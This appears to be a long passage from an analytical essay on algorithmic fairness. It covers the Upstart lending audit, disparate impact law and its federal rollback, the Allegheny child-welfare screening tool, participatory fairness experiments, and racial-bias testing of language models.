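The Student Borrower Protection Center, which campaigns on student debt, requested quotes on Upstart's website for refinancing $30,000 of student loans. The hypothetical applicants were all 24-year-old New Yorkers with the same job, income and savings, and differed only in the college they had attended. According to Protect Borrowers' *New Report Finds Educational Redlining Penalizes Borrowers Who Attended Community Colleges*, a graduate of Howard University, a historically Black university, would pay $3,499 more over five years than a graduate of New York University.

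Relman Colfax's first report, in 2021, summarised Upstart's reply. Upstart said that the Center had collected its 26 quotes over two and a half months, and that changes to the model and the applicant's credit report during that time explained about half of the price differences. The Center disputed this.

Upstart then told a group of senators that the model sorted about 2,700 colleges into eight groups, mainly by their students' average admission test scores. More than 95% of historically Black colleges fell in the bottom half. In July 2020 the Center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights law organisation, wrote to Upstart that this grouping caused an unjustified disparate impact on Black borrowers.

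Upstart stopped using test scores and grouped colleges by their graduates' incomes instead. It also adjusted the incomes for more than 400 colleges where at least 80% of students belonged to one minority racial group. Suppose graduates of these colleges earn $40,000 on average and graduates of all others earn $50,000. The model would treat a college in the first group whose graduates earn $44,000 like a college in the second whose graduates earn $55,000, because both are 10% above their group's average. Federal law counts a college as Hispanic-serving if at least 25% of its students are Hispanic, so many Hispanic-serving colleges got no adjustment. Relman Colfax tested the model only after these changes, so its results don't show whether the changes helped Howard's graduates.

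Under the agreement, published by the NAACP Legal Defense Fund (2020), Relman Colfax would choose the tests after consulting Upstart and the two groups. This gave the groups more influence over the measures than Black job seekers had in New York, although Black borrowers had not elected either group to speak for them. Upstart could still reject the recommendations.

### Estimating race from names and addresses

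American lenders usually don't know an applicant's race unless the loan is a mortgage. Relman Colfax therefore used estimates from a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which federal regulators have also used. It starts with the racial mix of people who share the applicant's surname and adjusts it for where she lives:

P(race | surname, place) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(place | race)

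The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so the last step is to scale the results until they add up to 100%. Suppose 40% of people with a certain surname are Black and 60% are white, and the applicant's neighbourhood is home to three in every 10,000 Black Americans and one in every 10,000 white Americans. The weights are 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, which gives a 67% chance that she is Black. The analysis would count her as two thirds of a Black applicant and one third of a white one because, as Relman Colfax explained in its second report, it did not assign each applicant to a single race.

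Splitting people this way can hide a gap. For example, 100 applicants might each have an estimated 50% chance of being Black. If 50 of them are Black, and the model approves 40% of the Black applicants and 60% of the white ones, the estimated approval rate is 50% for both groups. In practice, the estimated chances vary much more from person to person, so the measured gap would shrink rather than vanish. The method can also exaggerate a gap, for example if Black people who live in mostly Black neighbourhoods are poorer than those who live elsewhere.

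New York City forbids such estimates of race in its hiring audits, which leaves many applicants with no recorded race. Relman Colfax had an estimate for everyone but considered those for Native American and multiracial people too unreliable to use, so it didn't test how the model treated these groups.

A lender that puts an applicant's neighbourhood into its model could be breaking the law, because the neighbourhood might work as a proxy for race. But an auditor needs the same information to find out whether the model disadvantages Black applicants.

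### The gap and the search for another model

Upstart's model first predicts how likely an applicant is to default and how likely she is to repay early, which costs investors interest. A second step turns these predictions into an interest rate. The applicant gets an offer if that rate is below at least one lender's maximum. Racial gaps will therefore tend to appear in approvals at lenders with a low maximum and in prices at lenders with a high one.

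For approvals, Relman Colfax used the impact ratio, which divides each group's approval rate by that of white applicants (or of men, for women). It investigated any statistically significant ratio below 0.90, a stricter cut-off than the four-fifths rule. The firm argued that a lender can adjust an automated model and measure the effect quite precisely, which is much harder with a hiring test. For interest rates, it divided the difference between two groups' averages by the standard deviation among all applicants, and investigated results above 0.30. If Black applicants were offered 21% on average and white applicants 20%, with a standard deviation of five percentage points, the result would be 0.2 and the firm would not investigate.

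Only the approval ratio for Black applicants crossed a cut-off. Relman Colfax did not publish the ratio, so the public cannot tell whether it was 0.89 or far lower. National Mortgage News' *Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities* quotes Upstart calling such gaps "an industry-wide challenge driven by decades of racial inequities".

Upstart also had evidence that its model helped borrowers of every race. In its own tests, the model approved 27% more applicants than a traditional model would have, with increases of 23% to 29% across groups. But approvals can rise for every group while the gap between groups widens. If a traditional lender approved 50 of 100 white applicants and 40 of 100 Black applicants, and those numbers rose by 29% and 23%, the impact ratio would fall from 0.80 to 0.76.

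To find a less discriminatory model, Relman Colfax tried many combinations of Upstart's variables, leaving some out each time, then adjusted the model's settings and retrained it. The firm used estimates of race to guide the search, but none of the resulting models used race to score an applicant. The firm also ruled out any model that created a significant new gap for another group.

Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2022) compares two candidates with the model Upstart was using.

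| Compared with Upstart's model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Approval gap for Black applicants | Smaller | Ratio at least 0.90 |
| Prediction error | +4.8 points | +15.3 points |
| Loan offers accepted | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Lenders' and investors' expected profit | −3.6% | −12.2% |

Relman Colfax would probably have recommended Model 2 and rejected Model 4, but Upstart had replaced its own model before the analysis was finished. Relman Colfax therefore recommended a rule for future models, and this rule caused the final disagreement.

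### How much accuracy a lender may have to give up

Upstart tests a model by dividing its past loans into parts, training the model on all but one, and measuring the error on the part left out. It repeats this for each part. The error varies from part to part, so the average is uncertain. Relman Colfax calculated a standard error of 10 points for the average and proposed that Upstart accept any less discriminatory model whose average error fell within that range. Upstart wanted to compare the two models directly on each part.

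An invented example shows how the two methods can disagree.

| Part of the data | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error of the current model | 100 | 120 | 90 | 110 | 130 | 110 |
| Error of the alternative | 105 | 125 | 95 | 115 | 135 | 115 |

The current model averages 110, with a standard error of about 7 points. The alternative averages 115, which is within one standard error, so Relman Colfax would accept it. Upstart would reject it because it is 5 points worse on every part of the data.

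Upstart's direct comparison is the better method for telling which model is more accurate, because it removes the variation from parts of the data that are hard for both models. Upstart also argued that it depends on money from lenders and investors who are very sensitive to accuracy. These funders could invest elsewhere if its loans kept performing worse than promised.

Relman Colfax asked whether the difference in accuracy matters in practice. Upstart accepts that the error of any model it adopts could fall anywhere within a certain range, so it can hardly call another model in that range useless. Relman Colfax also had some evidence that small differences don't last. In one experiment, a less discriminatory model was 8.9 points worse on loans from the period used for training but only 0.4 points worse on later loans. However, the researchers had used some of the later data to choose the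 model's variables, which weakens this evidence. A stronger argument for Model 2 is that it predicted defaults as well as Upstart's model did. The expected fall in profit is also doubtful, because the calculation assumed that the current model's predictions were exactly right, while tests suggested that the model overestimated defaults.

Still, the standard error is a strange way to decide how much accuracy a business can acceptably lose, because it shrinks as the tester divides the data into more parts or collects more of it. Relman Colfax calculated that it would be about 5 points instead of 10 with the 15 or more tests that Upstart normally runs, though a 5-point loss would cost the business the same in either case. A limit on lost profit would be more direct, but someone would have to choose it.

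In its final report, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), Relman Colfax acknowledged that a court might agree with Upstart. But it warned that a lender that insists on equal accuracy will rarely if ever adopt a less discriminatory model, which could turn elaborate testing into "window-dressing". Developers have already tuned the existing model to maximise the chosen measure of accuracy, so almost any alternative will score slightly worse.

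Upstart adopted nearly all the other recommendations, including the 0.90 cut-off for starting a search, but planned to use its newest technique for reducing gaps mainly when the ratio fell below 0.80, because of the cost. According to a statement on Upstart's website, the company offered its own less discriminatory model, which it said could substantially narrow approval gaps, but Relman Colfax did not check this claim. Upstart also proposed lower rates for disadvantaged applicants, identified by neighbourhood. The two groups and the law firm declined to endorse this programme.

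So the groups got better testing and unusually detailed public reports, but no say over which model Upstart used.

### Why disparate impact gives outsiders a lever

Relman Colfax found no evidence that any single variable in Upstart's model acted as a close proxy for race, but it could not rule out proxies that the model created by combining variables. In lending, disparate treatment includes using a close proxy for race, even with good intentions. If the law prohibited only disparate treatment, the investigation would probably have ended with that finding.

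Under disparate impact, a court asks three questions about a lender's model:

1. Does it disadvantage a protected group disproportionately?
2. Does it serve a legitimate business need?
3. Could another model serve that need with less effect on the group?

Civil rights groups can therefore challenge a model without proving that anyone intended to discriminate. The third question matters most for AI, because developers can produce and compare thousands of models. If one of them performs as well with a smaller gap, the lender may have to switch to it. The threat of such a claim gave Upstart a reason to negotiate. In 2020 the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) also required Upstart to research less discriminatory models, as a condition of a letter saying the agency did not intend to act against the company.

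The disparate impact doctrine comes from employment law. JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026) explains that the Supreme Court established it in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* in 1971 and Congress wrote it into law in 1991. In 2015 the Supreme Court confirmed that it also applies to housing, including mortgages. For other loans, such as most of Upstart's, it has rested on lower court decisions and on Regulation B, the federal rule that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. An agency can change a regulation without Congress, so the doctrine was easier to remove from non-mortgage lending than from employment.

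### The federal retreat and the states

On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (2025), which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". Trump told all agencies to give its enforcement low priority. Agencies responsible for fair lending had 45 days to review pending cases that relied on it, and all agencies had 90 days to review existing court orders and settlements. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights objects in *Trump's Executive Order* that this pushed agencies to ask courts to lift protections already won.

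But a president cannot repeal a law, so the government has also tried to reinterpret it. On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, concluded that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's (EEOC) guidelines on disparate impact were unconstitutional. According to *Justice Department Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution*, an employer need only show that a hiring practice is reasonable, is useful or helps serve a valid business purpose. An applicant who sues must prove that the practice caused the gap and identify an "equally effective" alternative with less unequal results.

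The opinion concerns employment, but Upstart could use the same standard to defend its position. If "equally effective" means equally accurate, Model 2 fails that standard. Relman Colfax pointed out in 2022 that some courts read the phrase less strictly and that the federal housing department had refused to adopt it.

The opinion doesn't bind the courts. The law firm AGG notes in *DOJ Concludes Title VII Disparate Impact Liability Is Unconstitutional* that the opinion leaves the employment statute and existing precedents unchanged, so workers can still sue. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports that the opinion makes it harder for companies to decide whether to keep looking for unequal outcomes. An employer that tests its software may find evidence that a private plaintiff could use, and if it acts on the results, it may be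 accused of favouring a race.

In November 2025, the CFPB proposed removing disparate impact from Regulation B and barring commercial lenders from using race or sex to decide who qualifies for special credit programmes. The first change would take away the clearest legal basis for demanding a search like Relman Colfax's. Borrowers could still argue in court that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act itself covers unequal effects, but the Supreme Court has never decided that question.

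Some states have continued to apply their own discrimination laws to unequal effects. In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general reached a $2.5 million settlement with the student lender Earnest over its underwriting. The state alleged, among other things, that Earnest had disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants by using the average default rate at their colleges. This allegation closely resembles the original complaint against Upstart. In December 2025 New Jersey adopted detailed rules on disparate impact that cover lending, housing and employment, although it had proposed them before Trump's order. These state protections may not be secure either, because Trump told the U.S. attorney general to examine whether federal law overrides such laws.

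### Equal treatment and the legacy of exclusion

Supporters of the order believe that fairness is owed to individuals. They think a lender should judge all applicants by the same rule, based on each person's likelihood of repaying, and that a difference between group averages does not show that the lender has wronged anybody. According to Manatt's *DOJ*, Assistant Attorney General T. Elliot Gaiser wrote that the Constitution guarantees equal treatment but has never guaranteed equal outcomes. On this view, if a company is liable for every gap it can't justify, its safest course is to adjust its decisions until the gap disappears, which means taking race into account.

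This objection applies even to a model that doesn't use race, because developers who choose Model 2 do so for its effect on Black applicants. An applicant whom the old model would have approved may be refused as a result, and she could reasonably say that she lost her loan because of a decision about race. In 2009 the Supreme Court ruled for white firefighters in New Haven, Connecticut, after the city threw out the results of a promotion exam because too few Black candidates had done well. Another, more practical argument is that an inaccurate model can harm the people it is meant to help by approving them for loans they cannot repay.

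Defenders of disparate impact reply that a neutrally worded rule can still prolong the effects of earlier exclusion. Upstart's ranking of colleges by test scores, for example, did not mention race. Relman Colfax described how American housing programmes of the 1930s openly favoured white families, which helped create today's wealth gap. A typical white family has nearly ten times the wealth of a typical Black family. Black and Hispanic Americans are also more likely to have no credit record, and it is hard to build one without first getting credit. A lender that rewards wealth and a long credit history therefore passes on some of the old disadvantage, whatever its intentions.

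Lending data can also hide a model's mistakes, since Upstart's next model learns nothing from the applicants the current one wrongly refused. A law that prohibits only intentional discrimination gives the company little reason to look for this error. Such a law is also hard to apply to a model, which has no intentions and whose developers may not know why it ranks one applicant above another.

The equal-treatment argument is weakest when two models are equally accurate. The lender has to choose one, and since each would apply a single formula to everyone, choosing the model with the larger racial gap is no more neutral than choosing the other. The New Haven ruling does not clearly forbid choosing the model with the smaller gap, because the city had discarded the results of people who had already taken the exam. The Court said an employer may consider how to give all races a fair opportunity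 while it is still designing a test.

The argument is stronger when the lender has to give up accuracy, and stronger still when the lender adjusts figures based on people's race. Upstart came close to this when it raised the graduate income figures it used for colleges with mostly minority students. That adjustment may have corrected an unfair comparison, but it is harder to defend as equal treatment than Model 2.

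The order also exaggerates when it describes disparate impact as a "near insurmountable presumption" of discrimination. Relman Colfax said it was not unusual for a credit model to have a significant gap for at least one group, and that such a gap alone did not prove a violation. A lender can keep a model that serves a real need if nobody can find a suitable alternative.

Even the Justice Department's opinion would still allow liability when unequal effects "give rise to a strong inference of intentional discrimination", according to a passage quoted in Religion Clause's *DOJ Opinion Says EEOC's Title VII Rules on Disparate Impact Are Unconstitutional* (2026). A company might be liable on that basis if it knew of an equally accurate model with a smaller gap and refused to use it without giving a reason, but it could avoid this risk by never looking for such a model.

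## Child welfare screening and experiments that ask affected people to choose

Upstart's critics wanted a lending model with a smaller racial gap, but some parents and social workers have questioned whether child welfare agencies should predict families' futures at all, an objection that no fairness measure can capture. The best-studied predictive model in child welfare is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which a Pennsylvania county introduced in 2016 to help decide whom to investigate for child neglect.

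Researchers have also run experiments in which ordinary people choose or invent fairness measures. The experiments give some idea of what people would choose if institutions let them, but hardly any can show whether racialised people would choose differently from everyone else.

### What the Allegheny score predicts and how call screeners use it

Allegheny County includes Pittsburgh and has 1.2 million residents. When someone reports suspected abuse to its Department of Human Services (DHS), state law requires an investigation. But most reports concern neglect, such as inadequate housing or poor hygiene, and for those a call screener decides whether to send an investigator or close the matter. A software tool gives the screener a risk score to help with that decision.

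According to Allegheny County DHS (2024), the score estimates the probability that a judge will order the child's removal from home within two years. The county's public page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, instead describes it as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm". Some children suffer harm that nobody reports, and a court may remove a child who would have been safe at home. Predicting removal, like predicting re-arrest, therefore means predicting what officials will do.

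Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, explain that the model uses records on everyone named in the report, including earlier reports, court cases and time in jail. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan built the tool for the county and have interests in a data consultancy. They say the model does not use race. HRDAG's *How Data Analysis Confirmed the Bias in a Family Screening Tool* lists race among the inputs, but the developers are the better authority, and jail records could act as a proxy for race anyway.

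The tool gives each child in the household a score from 1 to 20 and uses the highest. If that score is 18 or more and a child is under 16, the screener sees a "high risk" label instead of a number. The county then investigates by default, and only a supervisor can overrule this. If every score is 12 or lower and no child is under seven, the tool recommends closing the matter. In all other cases, the screener sees the number and decides. Investigators never see the score.

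The county's best argument for the tool is the weakness of the earlier process. Screeners could already look up the same records, but they had little guidance on how to use them and almost never learned what happened to the families afterwards. NCJA, an American criminal justice association, quotes the department's director, Erin Dalton, as saying that nobody should have to make 14,000 to 16,000 such decisions a year "with incredibly imperfect information".

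Allegheny County DHS's *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019) dates the project to a 2014 call for proposals. The county's web page lists "community engagement" among the steps that followed, along with an ethical review and independent evaluations. It names the evaluators and the two ethicists, who approved the tool largely because it was more accurate than the previous approach. It names no parents or community groups, and does not explain what the county asked community members. The call for proposals had already specified predictive modelling, so the county probably did not ask them whether to use it.

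### The racial gap with and without the score

Black people make up 13.5% of the county's population, but about half of all neglect reports involve a Black child. A screening tool can only affect how the county responds to reports, not whom people report.

Before the county had the tool, screeners investigated reports involving Black children at a rate 10.9 percentage points higher than reports involving only white children. Rittenhouse and colleagues analysed 79,725 neglect reports from 2010 to 2019 and estimated that the tool cut this gap by 3.3 points. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compared the screeners' actual decisions with those the score alone would have produced.

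| Who decides | Black–white gap, Rittenhouse and colleagues | Black–white gap, Cheng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Screeners without a score | 10.9 points | |
| The score alone | | 20 points |
| Screeners who see the score | 7.6 points | 9 points |

The findings that the tool corrected the screeners and that the screeners corrected the tool can both be true if people and models make different mistakes. Screeners told Cheng and colleagues that they considered the family's whole situation and adjusted for the algorithm's limitations. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman, 2026) found something similar in transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers ignored middling scores and noticed extreme ones, but rarely changed their decisions to match. They explained that the algorithm relied too heavily on old records and had no information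 about the context.

If screeners mostly ignore the score, the default must account for much of the tool's effect. The figures support this. Among reports with scores of 18 or more, the racial gap was 9.2 points before the tool was introduced, and the tool cut it by 6.0 points. The overall gap partly reopened in later years, but the reduction among high-risk reports lasted.

Rittenhouse and colleagues dismiss the comparison with the score alone as "purely theoretical", since the county never meant the tool to work without people. They are right that the 20-point gap never occurred, but the figure is still useful because it shows what could happen if the county gave screeners less discretion, as the high-risk default already does for some families.

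A smaller gap in investigations could mean that the county investigated fewer Black families needlessly, or that it investigated more white families. The study's error figures help show which happened. They are shares of all neglect reports in each group, so the first row below is a false positive share, the measure Amsterdam chose.

| Share of neglect reports | Black, before | Black, after | White, before | White, after |
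|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigated, no removal within six months | 42.8% | 41.2% | 37.0% | 35.6% |
| Investigated, no allegation substantiated | 24.8% | 20.2% | 21.7% | 17.8% |
| Not investigated, child removed within six months | 3.0% | 2.7% | 1.5% | 1.2% |

Investigations that led to no removal became slightly rarer for everyone, but the gap between the groups barely changed, from 5.8 points to 5.6. The gap in investigations that substantiated no allegation narrowed more, from 3.1 points to 2.4. The developers think the tool mainly added investigations of white families at high risk of removal. That may have protected white children whom screeners used to overlook, but it does little for Black mothers who complain of repeated, needless investigations.

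Rittenhouse and colleagues estimate that the tool also cut the gap in removals within three months by 1.7 percentage points, or 48%. They compared neglect reports with abuse reports, which the county must investigate whatever the score. The result is significant only at the 10% level, although a simpler before-and-after comparison gives stronger evidence of a similar effect. Allegheny County DHS's *Evaluation Findings on the Use of Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* reports a 73% reduction, from 4.3% to 1.2%, but only among families the county investigated. The 48% estimate covers everyone reported, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

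### The outside audit and the replies to it

The ACLU and the non-profit Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG) audited the tool using data and model weights from the county. The ACLU's *The Devil is in the Details* reports that the tool's rules would label 33% of Black households "high risk", compared with 20% of other households.

Part of the audit examines the rule that gives a whole household its highest child's score. In the ACLU's example, children aged 5, 10 and 15 score 5, 10 and 18. The report is about the five-year-old, whose score is low, but the family is labelled "high risk". The rule also makes larger families more likely to get a high score. Each score covers 5% of the children in the developers' test data, so 15% of children score 18 or more. If children's scores were independent, a household with three children would have a 39% chance (1 − 0.85³) of reaching 18, compared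 with 15% for a household with one child. Siblings share many of the same records, so the true difference is smaller. But reports involving Black children tend to involve more children, so the rule probably widens the racial gap.

The county's reason for the rule is that its staff must assess every child in a household, as they did before the tool existed. But the county could still show screeners each child's score separately. How to display the scores is a policy decision, but the developers treated it as a technical one. They had described another choice, the cut-off for including variables, as "rather arbitrary".

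The ACLU also objects to the use of criminal justice and behavioural health records, since authorities have long targeted some communities more than others. Parents cannot change some of these records, such as juvenile probation from years ago. The auditors did not try to establish whether the tool was fair. They pointed out that it both predicts and influences the agency's own future actions, so its apparent accuracy is partly circular. Courts removed fewer than half of the children who received the highest possible score.

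The ACLU asked the county for comment twice in early 2023 and had received none when it published. By contrast, the county had responded to press coverage the year before. In April 2022 the Associated Press reported research by Cheng and colleagues, including the finding that social workers disagreed with the score about a third of the time (reprinted by Medical Xpress, 2022). Allegheny County DHS published a reply disputing several points, and the researchers also corrected parts of the story.

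The tool still appears to be in use, since the county's website described it in the present tense in October 2026. Concerns about racial bias led Oregon to stop using a similar tool and contributed to California's decision to abandon its plans for one. Larimer County in Colorado, which was testing a tool modelled on Allegheny's in 2022, planned to let families see their scores, which would at least allow them to dispute the scores. One of Larimer's managers told the Associated Press that it would be "unethical not to share the score with families" (WHYY, *An algorithm that screens for child neglect raises concerns*).

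### Parents and workers who questioned prediction itself

Stapleton and colleagues held seven workshops with 35 people who had experienced the child welfare system or worked in it, and published the results in *Imagining New Futures Beyond Predictive Systems in Child Welfare* (2022). Participants worried that predictive models would continue or worsen the system's existing problems. They proposed using data to support families instead, as well as alternatives with little or no technology.

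Such answers are very useful to a county deciding how to spend its money, though they don't help an auditor choose between comparing error rates and comparing selection rates. If a family's real problem is bad housing, accurately predicting that a judge will remove the child does not fix the housing. A county could still use the prediction to help that family first, so the objection is strongest where a high score leads only to an investigation.

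Thirty-five volunteers cannot represent every affected family, and families disagree among themselves. Relatives made 17% of the neglect reports that Rittenhouse and colleagues studied. A grandmother who calls the hotline may want an investigation that the child's mother fears, and both may be Black. The child has the most at stake in either kind of mistake but may be too young to take part in a workshop.

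### What people choose when researchers offer them measures

Most experiments address a narrower question than the workshops did. In an early one, *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness* (2019), Srivastava, Heidari and Krause asked lay people to compare pairs of hypothetical algorithms, and used the answers to work out which fairness measure best matched each person's judgement. The scenarios concerned the risk of reoffending and the risk of skin cancer. In both, people's choices best fitted statistical parity, which requires equal selection rates, even after the researchers explained the alternatives. Neither side in the COMPAS dispute had based its case on that measure.

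People choose differently when they can write their own rules. The 18 participants in the credit study by Luo and colleagues produced 47 fairness criteria, and only 15 used a standard measure unchanged. The largest group, 18 criteria from 12 people, concerned how the model works rather than whom it approves. Some participants wanted credit history to count most. Nine wanted to ban certain information, such as gender, foreign worker status or whether the applicant had a telephone. They also wanted to protect groups that the law does not protect, including unskilled workers and people with several dependants.

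Experience shaped some of these choices. One participant explained, "I'm an immigrant. I was rejected before for that reason," and wanted protection against bias by nationality or race. But 13 of the 18 participants mostly tried to imagine what other people might suffer, and only five reasoned from their own disadvantages. So people in an affected group will not necessarily choose a measure that favours it.

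The demand to ban information is the hardest to evaluate. The American hospital score left out race, yet sick Black patients were still passed over, so a ban may not protect the people who ask for it. A ban can also make bias harder to correct. An expert could reasonably call the demand a mistake, but it may also express a different value. An immigrant might object to a bank counting her nationality against her even if the bank could prove that doing so raised approvals for immigrants overall. It's not obvious that this proof should change her mind.

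Participants also asked for eight criteria that combined measures, all of which required the model to satisfy every part at once. Some fairness measures conflict, so a community that demands several of them can end up with a standard that no useful model meets. Someone then has to decide which demand to drop, and if the developer decides, the community loses much of its choice.

### What participants misunderstood

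The hiring study by Verheyden and colleagues is less encouraging about how well people understand these measures. Of its 70 participants, 42 correctly named the most disadvantaged group for a characteristic they had chosen. But the median score on a test of how the measures worked was only 43%, and people who understood more were no better at finding the bias. The software displayed the worst-off groups prominently, so participants could identify one without knowing what the numbers meant. Participants who already felt familiar with fairness measures were more confident but hardly more accurate.

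In the credit study, by contrast, participants averaged 89% on a quiz. They had a researcher's help and answered multiple-choice questions, while those in the hiring study worked online and wrote most of their answers in their own words. The tests were too different to compare the scores directly, but the personal help probably made a difference.

Verheyden and colleagues suggest giving more weight to participants who demonstrate understanding. This would stop a confident person from steering a group with a misreading, but it would also shift influence to people with more education or free time. The HR professionals in the study did no better than the job seekers, and the measures can confuse specialists too. When discussing possible misunderstandings, the researchers describe a high impact ratio as a sign of unfairness, although by their own definition a low one indicates discrimination.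 Teaching people before they choose seems fairer than discounting their answers afterwards.

The wording of a question can affect answers as much as participants' understanding does. Jackson, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Bias Detection*, asked 110 online participants to assess government uses of AI, such as allocating public housing or predicting which families were at risk of child neglect. Ninety per cent agreed that AI should consider people's needs and well-being. Yet 49.5% agreed that an algorithm should pursue only its main goals and disregard people's needs, so an agency could claim public support for either position by quoting one figure. If the same people answered both questions, at least 39% agreed with both statements, even though they contradict each other.

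The researchers' introduction may also have influenced the answers. They showed participants a video about AI bias and excluded anyone who failed questions on it. Participants then met Eric, a fictional social worker concerned about housing and employment, whose sample answers appeared in red. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that Eric may have prompted people to emphasise social equity. A different character, such as a police officer or a taxpayer, might have led them to emphasise other concerns.

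### Too few people to compare racial groups

None of these 2026 studies can establish whether racialised participants want different measures from white ones. The credit study had 18 participants from many national backgrounds, far too few to divide into groups. The hiring study compared job seekers with HR employees. Neither study offered race as a characteristic to examine, although participants could choose foreign worker status in one and nationality or language fluency in the other.

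Jackson and colleagues studied more people. Of the 130 who gave their background, 37 belonged to a racial or ethnic minority. But the researchers used a general variable for minority status instead of comparing racial groups, and they measured how risky people thought a mistake would be, not which fairness measure they preferred. They found no significant effect of minority status and concluded that public participation should focus on deliberation rather than demographic representation.

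That conclusion goes well beyond the evidence. If the study had compared the 37 with the other 93 on a yes-or-no question that divided people about evenly, the difference between the groups would have had a standard error of roughly 10 percentage points. The study would then have had a good chance of detecting a difference only if it was about 27 points or more. Black participants alone would have been an even smaller group. A city that cited this result as a reason not to seek out its Black residents would be mistaking a lack of data for evidence of agreement.

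The study offers some evidence that individuals differ for reasons other than their background. About 37% of the variation in risk ratings came from stable differences between people, some of whom consistently saw more danger than others. This is a reason not to let two or three representatives speak for a whole community.

### Whether affected people should choose

The best argument for letting affected people choose is that they know things auditors don't. In *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025) audited Uber's pay with British drivers and Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that represents gig workers. Drivers used their data protection rights to obtain their records, and 258 of them contributed 1.5 million trips. They also helped choose what to measure. Uber counts working time only from when a driver accepts a job until the passenger gets out, but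 an employment tribunal had ruled that waiting for a job counts too. An auditor who accepted Uber's definition would have missed the unpaid waiting. If a driver earns £60 from three hours of driving and two of waiting, her hourly pay is £20 by Uber's definition and £12 by the tribunal's.

The audit found that drivers spent more time waiting after Uber introduced variable pricing in 2023, and that Uber took as much as half the fare on some trips. It examined pay rather than race, but it shows that participants can improve an audit by changing what it measures.

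People are worse at noticing faults in a system they have come to trust. In *All Eyes on the Ranker*, Rezk, Di Campli San Vito and colleagues (2026) held three workshops in which 21 people examined search engines. Participants identified harms that standard tests of search quality ignore, such as effects on how people form knowledge of the world. But when the researchers secretly manipulated some results, participants who had seen the better search engine perform well did not flag the manipulation. The researchers recruited participants on a university campus and described them by age and occupation, not race. The results suggest that affected people and technical auditors should check each other's work, because they miss different problems.

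Jackson and colleagues tested participants in a way that could not reveal this advantage. They scored people on whether they named the groups that the researchers had already listed as at risk, and participants found about half of them on average. Naming a group the researchers had overlooked counted as an error, although finding such groups is the main reason to ask the public.

Taking part also requires time. Luo and colleagues gave participants a $20 voucher for about 95 minutes of demanding work, less than $13 an hour, while consultants charge institutions for similar advice. A parent under investigation may have to give up wages or find childcare to attend a workshop, and may worry about criticising an agency that could take her children. Unless institutions pay properly and protect participants from retaliation, they will mostly hear from people with less to lose.

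Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020) make a more fundamental criticism in *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*. They warn of "participation-washing", in which an institution involves people to make a project look legitimate without giving them real influence. For example, an institution can hold a workshop after making the important decisions and then cite the workshop as evidence of consent. Rezk and colleagues cite research by Kallina and others which found that commercial priorities drive most stakeholder involvement.

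Allegheny County's unexplained reference to "community engagement" is open to this charge, though the lack of explanation does not prove that the engagement was empty. Amsterdam's Participation Council got variables removed but could not stop the pilot, and the British Home Office's dialogue with under-represented groups left the decision with the government. Asking people can still be worthwhile in such cases, because officials may learn something and change their plans, but officials should not describe it as letting the community choose.

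The experiments support asking affected people earlier in the process which harms matter, what information an agency may use and whether it should make predictions at all. These questions do not require statistical training. Experts can then explain which demands conflict, provided that the people who made them decide what to give up. The experiments do not justify asking a few residents to choose from a list of formulas and treating their answer as the community's will.

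The Uber drivers came closest to this because they had their own organisation and a legal right to their data. They did not have to wait for an invitation from Uber, nor did they have to accept its definition of work. But the audit still gave them no power over the pay algorithm, and Uber could keep using its own definition.

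## Language models and the tests for racial bias

Most of those experiments concerned systems that give one kind of answer, such as approving or refusing a loan. A large language model, the type of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, writes text in reply to whatever a user types (the prompt). The same model can draft a poem for one user and rank job applicants for another. Anyone who tests it for racial bias must therefore decide what to ask it, as well as which groups to compare and which measure to use.

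Tests for racial bias can give opposite results depending on what the tester asks. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) found that 19 models on average rated people with Black-sounding names as slightly more employable than people with white-sounding names. The same models rated the author of a text as much less employable when the text was in African American English.

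### Why measures for decisions fit chatbots poorly

To calculate a false positive rate, an auditor needs a decision about each person, a record of the real outcome and a way to assign the person to a group. When someone asks a chatbot for a cover letter, the chatbot makes no decision about them, there is no correct letter to compare its reply with, and the user seldom mentions their race. In *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI*, Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari (2025) add that replies vary even when the prompt stays the same, and that the link between a reply and any harm is often unclear. They suggest that offensive content in 1% of replies might be tolerable in a general chatbot but not in one that offers mental health support.

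Researchers have invented many substitute tests for racial bias. Truong and colleagues examine three that are all meant to measure stereotyping. One counts the words that distinguish a model's descriptions of one group from its descriptions of another, one compares how positive the sentences about each group are, and one scores emotions using a word list. They use different scales, and none has a threshold for an acceptable gap. A positive tone can also hide a stereotype. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models still relied on stereotypes about how African Americans grow up, but expressed them very positively, so a comparison of tone alone would have favoured the models.

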